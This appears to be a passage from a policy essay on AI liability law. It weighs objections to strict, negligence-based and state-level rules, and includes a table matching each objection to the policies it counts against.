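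But a country can also lose its lead if its safety rules are weak. A foreign government that steals an American model's weights gets the model without paying for the research, so legal pressure to protect weights helps American developers stay ahead. Accidents also cause delays. OpenAI, for example, had to pause some of its research after the Hugging Face attack.

### Which policies each objection counts against

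| Objection | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| Legal costs and mistaken verdicts make developers too cautious | All liability, although mistakes about reasonable care are a problem mainly for negligence |
| Developers withhold services and open models that mostly benefit other people | Mainly strict liability |
| Lawyers profit from violations that injured nobody | Statutes that award fixed sums without proof of injury |
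| Companies face duplicate and inconsistent rules | State rules rather than federal ones, especially on chatbots |
| States lack classified information and technical staff | State rules rather than federal ones |
| Delays let foreign rivals catch up | Any strict rule, whether state or federal |

Duplication among state laws is not a reason to want weaker rules, so someone who objects only to duplication should accept a single federal law as strict as the strictest state's. Some opponents of state laws would not accept one. NetChoice, for example, objected to the audits in the June federal draft. To be consistent, opponents of duplication would also have to object to the states' differing tort law, which that draft left in place.
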